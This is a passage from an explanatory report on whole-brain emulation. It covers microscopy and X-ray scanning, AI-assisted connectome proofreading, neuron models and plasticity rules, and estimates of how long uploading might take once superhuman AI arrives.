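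X-rays might eventually be faster than either method. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to map a human brain with the intense X-rays from particle accelerators, and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single facility could scan a whole brain in a little over two years. However, the images will resolve only 300 nanometres, which is enough to show where cells lie and where their long fibres run, but not enough to show synapses. Reaching 15 nanometres would mean imaging 8,000 times as many voxels. Expanding the tissue first might make up part of the difference in resolution, but so far this is only a theoretical proposal.

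A superhuman AI would probably improve all of these machines. Software can already recover a clear image from a shorter, noisier exposure. But every voxel still has to receive enough electrons or light to be visible, so past a certain point the only way to finish sooner is to build more microscopes.

### Aligning and tracing

Imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. At two bytes per voxel, a one-year scan would generate 600 terabits of data a second, and storing it all would take about a seventh of the digital storage estimated to exist worldwide in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless think the data is manageable. Existing compression shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the rate to about 5 terabits a second. Google has moved data within its data centres at more than 2,000 times that rate.

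Software then aligns each image with its neighbours. Misaligned images are a leading cause of tracing errors, because a thin fibre in one section no longer lines up with its continuation in the next. The best software has reduced true misalignments to 0.06 percent of image pairs in some datasets. An axon (a neuron's output fibre) one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so at that rate it would meet about 30 misalignments, and many axons in a human brain are more than a hundred times as long.

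Tracing and proofreading come next. The average cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals such as larval zebrafish. That drop overstates progress towards human brains, because mammalian neurons are bigger and more branched. According to Schons, a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and cost about $1,000. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030, but a human connectome would still cost $86 billion at that price.

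In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated what mapping a mouse brain would take. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading, in which people correct the software's errors, would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The project could last 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report but say only that proofreading would cost upwards of $1 billion, so the higher range deserves some caution. On either figure, proofreading would cost several times as much as imaging.

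### How far AI has taken over proofreading

PATHFINDER, the Google system mentioned earlier, has made the biggest difference. It assembles many candidate neurons from the traced fragments, and a second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, rejects those with implausible shapes. Schons says that proofreading with PATHFINDER covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours and cost around $75 million at $10 an hour. He now thinks mapping a whole mouse brain might take about five years and $100 million.

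Proofreading a human brain scan would still take about 18 billion hours. This is far less than the 300 billion hours implied by the existing human sample, in which experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. But if a person had to be involved throughout, the work would occupy 10 million people for a year, so it would clearly have to be almost entirely automated.

Other tools have made smaller gains. *Autoproof* (2025) trained a model on corrections people had made to a map of the male fruit fly's nervous system, then let the model join fragments by itself. This saved about four person-years of work on a kind of map that usually takes 50 to 100. *Probe-EM* (2026), which needs no training on past corrections, reduced manual proofreading time by a third.

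General-purpose AI models are not yet good at proofreading brain maps without help. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on places where experts had corrected a map, mixed with places that needed no correction. The models had to judge whether the tracing was right, and guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored between 57 and 73 percent on fly and mouse tissue without seeing any examples. Smaller open models did little better than guessing until the researchers trained them on past corrections. The best of these then scored 95 percent at spotting wrongly split neurons and 91 percent at spotting wrongly merged ones, about the same as software built for the task.

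Those scores would still leave many errors to fix. The first complete fly map took about three million corrections, and a proofreader that got one decision in twenty wrong would make 150,000 mistakes on a job of that size. Models trained only on mouse and fly tissue also did worse on human tissue, where no system scored above 85 percent on splits or 77 percent on merges. Training data is scarcest for human tissue, because so few human neurons have a complete, corrected tracing. But none of these limits looks fundamental. Experts can usually find the answer in the images, and superhuman AI should be able to find it too, faster and more consistently. AI will probably remove proofreading more completely than any other part of the scan.

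Nobody has yet tested this on a whole mammalian brain. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete map by 2033. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a separate attempt to give more laboratories access to fast imaging. It features Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. He now wants to use the technology across biology.

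### Giving each neuron a barcode

Proofreading would be easier if every neuron carried a label that software could recognise anywhere along its length. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit research organisation, has built such a system, called PRISM. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into living neurons. Each neuron makes its own random combination, or barcode, of which 262,143 are possible. After expanding the tissue, researchers wash in antibodies that stick to a few of the proteins, photograph them, wash them out and repeat with the next few. If two fragments on either side of a damaged section have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron.

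The first results are promising. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* reports imaging about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times as accurate, and made it possible to reconnect fibres across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. Before these results, E11 Bio (2024) predicted that PRISM would make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper. The sample was about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, so that prediction still needs testing at scale.

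Barcodes can also reveal connections directly. *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits* (Becalick, Blot and colleagues, 2026) used rabies viruses carrying random barcodes. The viruses spread backwards across synapses, from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals, so reading the barcodes revealed both local and long-range connections for hundreds of neurons at once. This could teach modellers a lot about how circuits are organised, but the resulting map is far from complete.

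Neurons have to make the barcode proteins while they are alive, which is a much bigger drawback for uploading people than for mapping mouse brains. A person would need gene therapy throughout the brain well before death, and the technique would not work for someone who had already died. One of the better viruses that can enter the brain from the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. A human brain would also need more distinct barcodes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that even with 25 marker proteins, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. AI might design much better viruses, and it might also make barcodes unnecessary by learning to trace unlabelled tissue.

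### What electron microscopy misses

An electron micrograph shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. It doesn't reliably show which neurotransmitter the synapse releases, which receptors detect it on the other side, or which ion channels (the pores that carry electrical current) sit in the neuron's membrane. Two synapses that look the same can behave differently. Gap junctions, where current flows directly from one neuron to another, are about two nanometres wide and easy to overlook. Researchers can attach markers to specific proteins for electron microscopy, but they can use only one or two in each section. A model of the brain needs at least some of this information, though nobody yet knows how much.

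Expansion microscopy does better because antibodies can label particular proteins in the same tissue that shows the wiring. Researchers can label four to six proteins in one imaging pass and have reached about 20 by staining repeatedly. Each extra pass requires imaging the whole brain again, so 20 proteins would raise the 16,000 scope-years to between 64,000 and 80,000. Schons mentions that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. At five per pass, 200 labels would take 40 passes and 640,000 scope-years, which would remove most of the advantage of the faster optics.

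Choosing the wrong labels could be an irreversible mistake. When technicians dissolve the tissue with enzymes so that it can swell, any molecule they have not anchored to the gel washes away. Some kinds of electron microscopy also burn off each layer with an ion beam after imaging it, or shave it off and discard it. If researchers learned ten years later that a receptor they had not labeled was essential, they could not go back and look for it.

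There are partial remedies. Some expansion methods anchor most proteins to the gel, so technicians could store the blocks and stain them again later, if the protein they wanted had survived. They could also leave some of the preserved brain unscanned, but that would leave out part of the person. AI could also fill in missing labels. LICONN's developers trained a model to predict from structure alone where certain synaptic proteins would be, and its predictions were accurate in tissue it had not been trained on. Superhuman AI could probably infer much more, but only about molecules that affected something in the scan. If two synapses had different receptors but looked identical in the scan, the difference would be lost. The safest course is to find out from animals which labels matter before scanning people.

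### Scanning a living brain

All of this would matter less if a scanner could read a living brain without harming it. Superhuman AI might overcome some of the obstacles to this, but some are much firmer than others.

The limits on MRI are among the firmest. Its signal comes from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, and weakens in proportion to the volume of each voxel. Improving the resolution from 100 micrometres to 15 nanometres shrinks that volume about 300 billion times. Repeating a measurement improves the signal-to-noise ratio only by the square root of the number of repeats, so making up the loss would take about 10^23 repeats. At one per second, they would take far longer than the age of the universe. A magnet ten times stronger might improve the signal by a factor of tens, which is far too little to make up the loss. X-rays can in theory resolve 10 nanometres, but the dose required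 could damage even frozen tissue and would kill a living brain.

Visible light is less hopeless, although scattering limits it to roughly the outer millimetre of the brain. Researchers are testing chemicals that make living tissue more transparent and algorithms that undo some of the scattering, and AI could improve both. But even in perfectly clear tissue, an ordinary light microscope can't resolve details smaller than about 250 nanometres. Getting around that limit in a living brain would probably require putting labels or sensors throughout it.

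In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to scan nearby neurons and transmit the results wirelessly. Most neurons lie within a few tens of micrometres of a capillary, so the robots would not need to scan through deep tissue. However, a robot using light from inside a capillary still could not resolve details finer than a few hundred nanometres. A robot that left the capillary would tear the tissue, because the gaps between cells are only tens of nanometres wide. The robots would need probes hundreds of times thinner than themselves, and would have to reach some 170 trillion synapses without disturbing them.

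Sending two petabytes out of a living brain over a year would take about 500 million bits a second, which a good home internet connection can manage, so the argument that sending out that much data would harm the brain is weaker than it first appears. The greater difficulty is the raw images, which would contain about a million times as much data. The robots would therefore have to trace the neurons inside the brain and send out only a map of the wiring, without producing much heat in an organ that runs on about 20 watts. Today's computers are nowhere near efficient enough to do this, but no law of physics is known to rule it out. Synapses would also change while the robots worked, so a scan that took a year would combine parts of the brain from different months.

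A superhuman engineer would thus have little hope of scanning a living brain from outside the skull. Scanning it from within would be very hard but perhaps not impossible. Nobody has built anything close to the robots Kurzweil imagined, and testing them would take long trials in living animals. The destructive methods already work on small pieces of tissue, and extending them to a whole brain mostly requires building more machines. The first uploads, if there are any, will almost certainly come from brains destroyed by scanning.

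## Turning a brain scan into a working mind

A finished scan would show where every synapse is and roughly how big it is, but not how strongly a signal there affects the receiving neuron, how quickly the effect fades, or how the synapse changes with use. A computer can't run the wiring diagram without these facts, and the same wiring can behave very differently depending on them. Researchers can often predict what a neuron will do over the next few milliseconds, but they know much less about how it will change over hours and days.

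### A simple model neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that still behaves something like a real neuron. It adds up its inputs, constantly loses part of the total, and fires when the total gets high enough. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for all 127,400 neurons in the Berkeley fly model described earlier. Each neuron follows this equation:

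dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its voltage at rest, g is the input from other neurons, and T sets how quickly the voltage responds. With no input, v drifts back to v₀, and this drift is the leak. When a connected neuron fires, g jumps and then fades over about five milliseconds. If v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to v₀, and it can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

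In the fly model, v₀ is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 millivolts and T is 20 milliseconds. A spike at one synapse raises g by 0.275 millivolts. Because g fades quickly and v responds slowly, v rises by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore needs spikes at roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once to raise v by the 7 millivolts needed to reach the threshold. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software predicts from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and therefore whether its synapses raise or lower the next neuron's voltage.

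More detailed models simulate more of what happens inside each neuron. A Hodgkin-Huxley model replaces the single leak with separate equations for different ion channels, which open and close as the voltage changes. A compartmental model also divides the neuron into sections with their own voltages, because inputs that arrive on the same branch can combine there before they reach the rest of the cell. A model with many compartments takes about 100 times as much computation as a simple one, and researchers have to find values for all the extra parameters.

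This is difficult even in a worm. BAAIWorm, the worm model that crawls but cannot learn, divides 136 neurons into compartments less than two micrometres long and includes 14 kinds of ion channel. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its developers checked only five of those neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

### Signalling, learning and rewiring

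An emulation has to reproduce processes that run at very different speeds.

| Timescale | What happens | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages change and neurons fire | Well: the equations have held up in experiments for decades, though nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Fairly well: standard models exist |
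| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength lastingly | Poorly: models fit particular laboratory experiments |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Least of all |

Plasticity rules describe the slower changes. Under a common one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. Rules like this match what happens when researchers stimulate neurons in a fixed pattern in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life. Rules based only on spike timing also leave out the chemistry behind lasting change, which depends on chains of enzymes, genes switching on and the cell making new proteins. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect all of these.

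Researchers could work out better rules if they could watch the same synapses in a living brain for days. But the methods that can show every synapse only work on dead tissue, so each brain yields one picture. Recordings of living neurons last only minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found that in every species they examined, recordings were at least 100 times shorter than the animal's life.

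Most models leave out lasting changes in the brain, which produces a frozen emulation. It could probably respond sensibly for seconds or minutes. It might follow a sentence to the end, because neurons that are still active can hold the beginning in memory. Once that activity died away, the emulation would be the same as before, so it would have no memory of the conversation. It would be worse off than most people with severe amnesia, who can usually still learn new physical skills.

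### What wiring can predict

The fly model is the best evidence that wiring reveals a lot about the fast processes. To test it, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, first in the model and then, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would not, four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no extension every time would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that were compared with experiments, including these 106, 91 percent were correct. Excluding these 106, 84 percent were correct.

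Other results are less likely to be luck. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar signals activated the feeding neuron in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the strengths were correct. The model also made predictions that a count of synapses would have missed. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would discourage feeding.

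The model's failures show what it leaves out. Its neurons fire only when something drives them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. One type of neuron, called Phantom, appears to trigger feeding by silencing a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. Another type, Usnea, appears to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse. The model omits these, along with gap junctions, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be right.

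Training is another way to fill in missing numbers. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's visual system. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which reduced the unknown numbers from more than a million to 734. They then adjusted those numbers until the network could detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neurons. Experiments had already shown whether neurons of 32 types prefer light or dark, and the typical prediction across the ten best versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the neurons that real flies use to detect motion. Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers were bad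 at predicting which direction of motion neurons prefer, and training didn't make up for wiring that recorded only which types connect.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not fully determine how the model's neurons behaved. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model with the same wiring on the same task. In some, a neuron type called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward and downward versions differed by less than 0.4 percent in their average error on the task, so a test of how well the model detected motion would barely distinguish them. A single recording from a real T4c neuron would show which preference is correct.

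This is a serious problem for uploading. Researchers know what the fly's motion detectors do and can train a model to do the same job. But nobody could write down the job of the circuits that hold a particular person's memories, and recordings from a living human brain cover too few neurons to show which of the possible answers is right.

Better measurements of synapse strength would help. In a separate test, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks whose activity they already knew, then tried to predict that activity from the wiring. The correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.85 when only a tenth of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when four-fifths did. With even noisy estimates of each connection's strength, it stayed above 0.9 at every density tested. The result for sparse networks is encouraging because real brains are sparsely connected. The improvement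 from strength estimates is a good reason to choose a scanning method that captures the molecules that determine strength.

Fly research may also make wiring maps seem more informative than they are, because biologists already knew a lot about the circuits they tested. The review *Connectomes* (2026) concludes that, outside vision, wiring maps of the fly's senses have more often confirmed and filled in existing accounts than produced unexpected ones.

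Experiments on the worm show more clearly what a wiring map leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms one at a time and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, partly because neuropeptides carried them outside the synapses. Biologists have found 461 pairings between worm neuropeptides and their receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no worm simulation that included any of them.

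### What newer maps add

The fly model covers only the brain, but much of a fly's behaviour depends on the nerve cord. A combined map of a female fly's brain and cord, published in June 2026, suggests that local circuits near the body parts involved run many behaviours without a central controller, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. Human spinal cords also contain circuits for movement and reflexes, so an upload would need either a scan of the cord or a good substitute.

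The primary paper on the male map is Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), which *Cell* published in September 2026. It sorts the neurons into 11,691 types and matches 97.5 percent of them to types in earlier maps of other flies. This supports the shortcut Lappalainen and colleagues used. If neurons of the same type behave alike in every fly, researchers can measure a type once and use the result for every neuron of that type. Human brains vary more, but a similar approach would probably be essential, since nobody could measure 86 billion neurons separately.

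Berg and colleagues also found that neurons specific to males, or shaped differently in the two sexes, make up only 4.8 percent of the male's central brain, although males and females court and fight very differently. Small differences in wiring can evidently have large effects. Even after an estimated 44 person-years of proofreading, only 40.1 percent of the map's detected connections had a proofread neuron at both ends, because the finest branches are the hardest to attach. Models built on such maps work surprisingly well without the missing connections, but those connections may matter much more for an individual's memories than for a reflex that all flies share.

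Researchers have also begun to link wiring maps to learning. The elephantnose fish senses its surroundings with electric pulses, and part of its brain learns to cancel the interference those pulses cause. Biologists already knew that some neurons there learn quickly and others slowly, but not why the region has both. As Columbia's Zuckerman Institute explains in *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, the wiring map showed that each fast-learning cell is paired with a slow-learning one. The fast cells are easily misled by random noise, and the slow cells keep the result stable. Januszewski and Jain call the resulting model the most complete mechanistic account of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The map explained how known kinds of plasticity work together, but it didn't reveal the plasticity rules themselves, which scientists had studied in living tissue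 for decades.

### Inferring the rules from recordings

To find the missing rules, superhuman AI would need many examples of how neurons of different types, starting in different states, change over time in response to different inputs. It could get these examples from recordings of living brains, experiments on cultured neurons, or simulations of molecules.

Recordings of brain activity are the most obvious source for the rules neurons follow, but scans such as functional MRI average over thousands or millions of neurons. Many different rules would produce the same average, so even a superhuman AI couldn't tell from these scans alone which rules are right. Recordings of single neurons are much better. Simeon and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Extending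 that to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A superhuman AI might need fewer, but two minutes is still far too short to show most learning.

Researchers also learn more by interfering with a brain than by only watching it. If two neurons are active together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both, and activating one helps show which. A complete map of these influences is called an effectome. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that the fly's brain may behave largely as many small, independent groups of neurons, which would let researchers study them one group at a time. Nobody could run such experiments throughout a living person's brain.

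AI could instead learn how structure relates to activity in small animals and apply that to a human scan. Google's team has released preliminary data that combines the activity and wiring of the same larval zebrafish, the kind of example such an AI would need. Training on such data is probably the best way to learn the fast rules. It would help less with the slow ones, because a few hours of activity followed by a single scan show very little about how the wiring came about.

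### Testing millions of cultured neurons

Experiments on cultured neurons can measure the slow rules directly. Robots would grow human neurons from stem cells in plates with hundreds of small wells, and stimulate each neuron in a set way, with or without chemicals such as dopamine. Minutes or days later, they would fix the neuron and measure its molecules and synapses under a microscope. Fixing kills the neuron, so to follow a change over time, the robots would have to treat many similar neurons the same way and fix them at different times.

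At scale, each measurement might cost $30 to $100. By a rough estimate, a million measurements would take 60 microscopes about a year and cost around $100 million. A hundred million measurements would take 6,000 microscopes and cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than some estimates for scanning the brain itself.

Nobody knows how many measurements it would take. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rule. But if human neurons came in as many types as Berg and colleagues found in the fly, a million measurements would allow only about 85 for each type. Testing four patterns of stimulation in five chemical conditions, at four moments each, would use up 80 of them. If the rules also depend on which other neurons are nearby, the number needed could easily reach a hundred million or more.

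AI could reduce the number of experiments by choosing the most informative ones, but it couldn't make neurons grow much faster, and they take one to three months to mature. Even a mature neuron in a dish has never been part of a brain that slept, felt hungry or learned to talk, so it might follow different rules from a neuron in an adult brain.

### Simulating the molecules

Simulation would avoid the need to grow neurons. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are small bumps on the receiving neuron. A computer could simulate how the molecules inside a spine move and react, and how the synapse changes as a result. The simulation would record every molecule at every moment, so one run might be as useful as 10 to 100 laboratory measurements.

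This currently costs far too much. Bartol and colleagues (2025) simulated about 1,000 molecules in one spine for ten seconds of biological time, which took around 2,400 hours on a single processor core. Learning takes minutes to hours, so a useful simulation would have to run 100 to 1,000 times longer. It would also need many more chemical reactions, which might multiply the cost by another 10 to 100. Even on graphics processors, each simulation would then cost between $20,000 and $2 million. If 10,000 to 100,000 of them could replace a million experiments, the total would be between $200 million and $200 billion.

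Superhuman AI could help much more with simulation than with laboratory work, because it could invent better algorithms as well as choose what to simulate. Tracking every molecule is probably wasteful if a few quantities, such as the average concentration of an enzyme, determine the outcome. But a simulation also requires data on how fast each reaction runs and how tightly each pair of molecules binds. Laboratories haven't measured many of these numbers, and an error in one could spread to every rule derived from it. The most practical approach is probably to derive candidate rules from simulations and check them with experiments.

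Whichever method works, researchers might not have to repeat most of the work for each person, because people probably share most of their plasticity rules. Where genetic differences change the rules, researchers could use a good simulation to predict from a person's DNA what their versions of the proteins do. Laboratory experiments would be harder to adapt, since they might need new neurons with the relevant genes.

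### If the rules are slightly wrong

An emulation with small errors in its plasticity rules might seem fine at first, because it would start with the person's wiring, and so with their memories and habits. But it would learn a little differently from then on, and the differences could add up. Some drugs and genetic differences change how living people think and feel while leaving them recognisable. Long-term use of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, changes how people process emotions, and long-term use of benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, makes it harder to form memories. Swapping one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An emulation with comparable errors might likewise sound like the original while its mood, judgement and personality slowly moved away from theirs. It might also drift into states that no living brain can enter, and nobody can say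 what it would be like then.

The opposing argument is that brains keep working despite damage and noise. People can lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. Two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, yet both behave normally. Artificial neural networks also keep working after engineers delete many of their connections or round off their numbers. If brains are at least as robust, an emulation wouldn't need perfect rules.

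How reassuring this is depends on the kind of error. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 10 percent, at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is wrong by only about 0.1 percent (10 percent divided by the square root of 10,000). If the model instead makes every input 10 percent too strong, nothing cancels and the total is 10 percent too high. Deleted connections and rounding errors are mostly random, but a wrong plasticity rule causes systematic errors because the emulation applies it at every synapse of the same type. LSD shows that a small systematic change can have a dramatic effect on the mind. If a hundredth of a typical 100-microgram dose reached the brain, there would be only about ten molecules for each synapse.

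Optimists can reply that errors this large should be easy to find. LSD also changes how small groups of neurons behave in a dish. If a model's neurons all behaved as if they were on LSD, researchers could find out by comparing a few of them with living tissue, long before anyone built a whole brain. This is a good reply when the errors have quick effects.

Slow errors are harder to catch. A rule that made certain synapses 0.1 percent too strong each day would make them 44 percent too strong after a year if nothing corrected it. Real neurons have a correction called homeostatic scaling, in which a neuron that fires too much weakens all its synapses together. An emulation that included it could keep its overall activity normal. But scaling preserves the relative strengths of a neuron's synapses, which memories probably depend on, so it wouldn't undo a bias that favoured some synapses over others.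 To reveal the problem, a day-long experiment on cultured neurons would have to detect a difference of 0.1 percent, far smaller than the normal variation between neurons.

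## How long uploading would take after superhuman AI arrives

Superhuman AI would finish some parts of uploading almost at once, such as correcting a wiring map or writing the software that runs the model. Other parts would go little faster than they do now, because neurons in a dish mature at their own pace and a test of lasting memory in a mouse takes weeks. The total time depends mostly on how much of this slow work there is.

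### What happens when AI speeds up only part of the work

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest at its old speed. The whole programme then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

where f is a share of the time the work would have taken without AI. Engineers call this Amdahl's law and first used it for computers with several processors. If a programme would take 40 years without AI, and AI does 90 percent of it 100 times faster, then S = 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. The programme takes about 4.4 years, and four of those years are the tenth of the work that AI could not speed up. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only another four months or so.

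| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Overall speed-up | Length of a 40-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 20 years |
| 90 percent | 9 | 4.4 years |
| 95 percent | 17 | 2.4 years |
| 99 percent | 50 | 10 months |

The same arithmetic applies to costs. The Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost about $250 million for imaging and at least $7 billion for proofreading. PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction would cut proofreading to roughly $90 million, but the total would fall only about 21-fold, to $340 million, and imaging would make up three quarters of that.

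The formula treats the slow part as fixed, which is too pessimistic for some of the work. Imaging is slow because there are few microscopes, and ten times as many would finish in a tenth of the time. AI could also design better experiments, so researchers would need fewer of them. But using ten laboratories doesn't shorten a two-month wait, and an experiment that depends on the result of the last one can't start early. For a programme with plenty of money, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order therefore sets the minimum time.

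### The shortest chain of steps

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long this chain of steps would take. It assumes that, with AI, tracing, proofreading and planning experiments take almost no time, and counts only the time needed for the remaining steps.

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and learn | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
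| Scanning, emulating and checking a mouse | 2–4 months | Each correction means another round of tests |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | The number of microscopes, plus several weeks of chemistry |

In the first step, AI would use molecular simulations and experiments on one batch of cultured neurons to write an initial working model of how neurons behave. It would then test the model on a second batch. The two batches would take three to six months. If simulations turned out to be a poor substitute for experiments, the work would need three or four batches and could take a year.

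The second step is a full trial in a mouse. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, researchers expect that mapping a mouse's brain alone will take another 10 to 15 years at the current pace. The memo's timeline has the scan taking weeks. This may be achievable, because a mouse brain is 2,400 times smaller than a human one, so about 80 of the faster expansion microscopes could image it in a month if they could be made sharp enough. Most of the time would go on building the emulation, comparing it with living mice and fixing errors. It would be sensible to destroy a person's brain by scanning it only after this trial had succeeded.

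The three steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo estimates a total of roughly six months "at the very optimistic end" and says it could easily take more than 12. Its summary more cautiously puts emulation several years after AGI.

The six-month estimate assumes that simulations replace most of the experiments, although a simulated measurement currently costs thousands of times as much as a real one. It also assumes that everything works the first time. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance of working the first time, all three would do so only one time in eight. The author optimistically estimates that one cycle of testing and rebuilding takes two months, so five failed cycles would add ten months.

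The third assumption is that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment early enough. Imaging a human brain in three months would take some 64,000 microscopes, which factories would have to build during the first two steps. The author thinks this is a modest industrial project, limited mainly by the supply of parts. That may be right for a world with superhuman AI. But the buyer would have to order the microscopes before the mouse trial had shown whether they recorded the right things. Waiting for the result would be safer, but it would delay imaging by the time needed to build the microscopes.

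A cautious programme might also emulate a monkey's brain before a human's, which the memo suggests without estimating how long it would take. A macaque's brain has less than a tenth the volume of a human's, so the microscopes built for the human scan could image it in a week or two. Preparing the tissue and testing the emulation would take much longer. A monkey trial would probably add at least as much time as the mouse trial, and more if researchers wanted to study the complicated social behaviour that makes monkeys worth testing.

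Learning errors that appear slowly are the biggest reason to doubt the short estimates. As the previous section explained, an error in the plasticity rules might become obvious only after a year of experience. At five times natural speed, the memo's limit for a human brain, an emulation would take about ten weeks to live through that year. A mouse emulation might run faster because it is smaller. However, researchers would have to repeat the test after every correction, and would need living animals that had been through a similar year for comparison.

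A less hopeful schedule might allow 12 months for the rules, three mouse trials of four months each, six months for a monkey and four for the human scan. That comes to 34 months, or just under three years, assuming nothing goes badly wrong.

### Why Amodei expects a longer wait

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked in neuroscience and biology before AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but would probably take longer than 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected those first 5 to 10 years to bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and a similar speedup in neuroscience, with cures for most mental illness.

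These predictions are hard to reconcile. Sandberg's median date for brain emulation, 2064, is 38 years away, and at ten times the normal pace the work would take less than four years. So Amodei must think that uploading would take well over a century without AI, that AI will speed it up less than the rest of biology, or that society will delay it. He mentions "significant technological and societal challenges" but discusses them in only one sentence.

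He argues that most important discoveries in biology are independent of one another, so a huge number of AI scientists could work on them at the same time. He is very sceptical that even they could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments and new equipment take time and need a certain number of attempts. This reasoning suggests that uploading might speed up less than biology in general, because it has an unusually long chain of steps that depend on one another and so would benefit less from having millions of scientists.

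The memo's estimate is much shorter partly because it is an estimate of how soon a well-funded programme could produce an emulation if AI had removed every intellectual obstacle and nobody had to wait for permission. Amodei was predicting what will probably have happened by a certain time, in a world where people may have other priorities. His AI is also less capable at the start. A programme that would take 40 years without AI could finish in one only if AI sped up about 98.5 percent of the work a hundredfold, leaving about seven months of work at the old speed. The memo's shortest times for the three steps already add up to those seven months, so it leaves almost no room for physical work that its author hasn't thought of.

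The memo's figure is best treated as a minimum. The technical work alone seems more likely to take one to five years after superhuman AI arrives than Amodei's ten or more, provided that someone funds it from the start.

### Other forecasts

Most published dates for uploading or brain emulation are not measured from the arrival of superhuman AI, and they were estimated in very different ways.

| Forecaster | Made | Method | Forecast |
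|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Extending exponential trends in computing and brain scanning | Uploading by the end of the 2030s |
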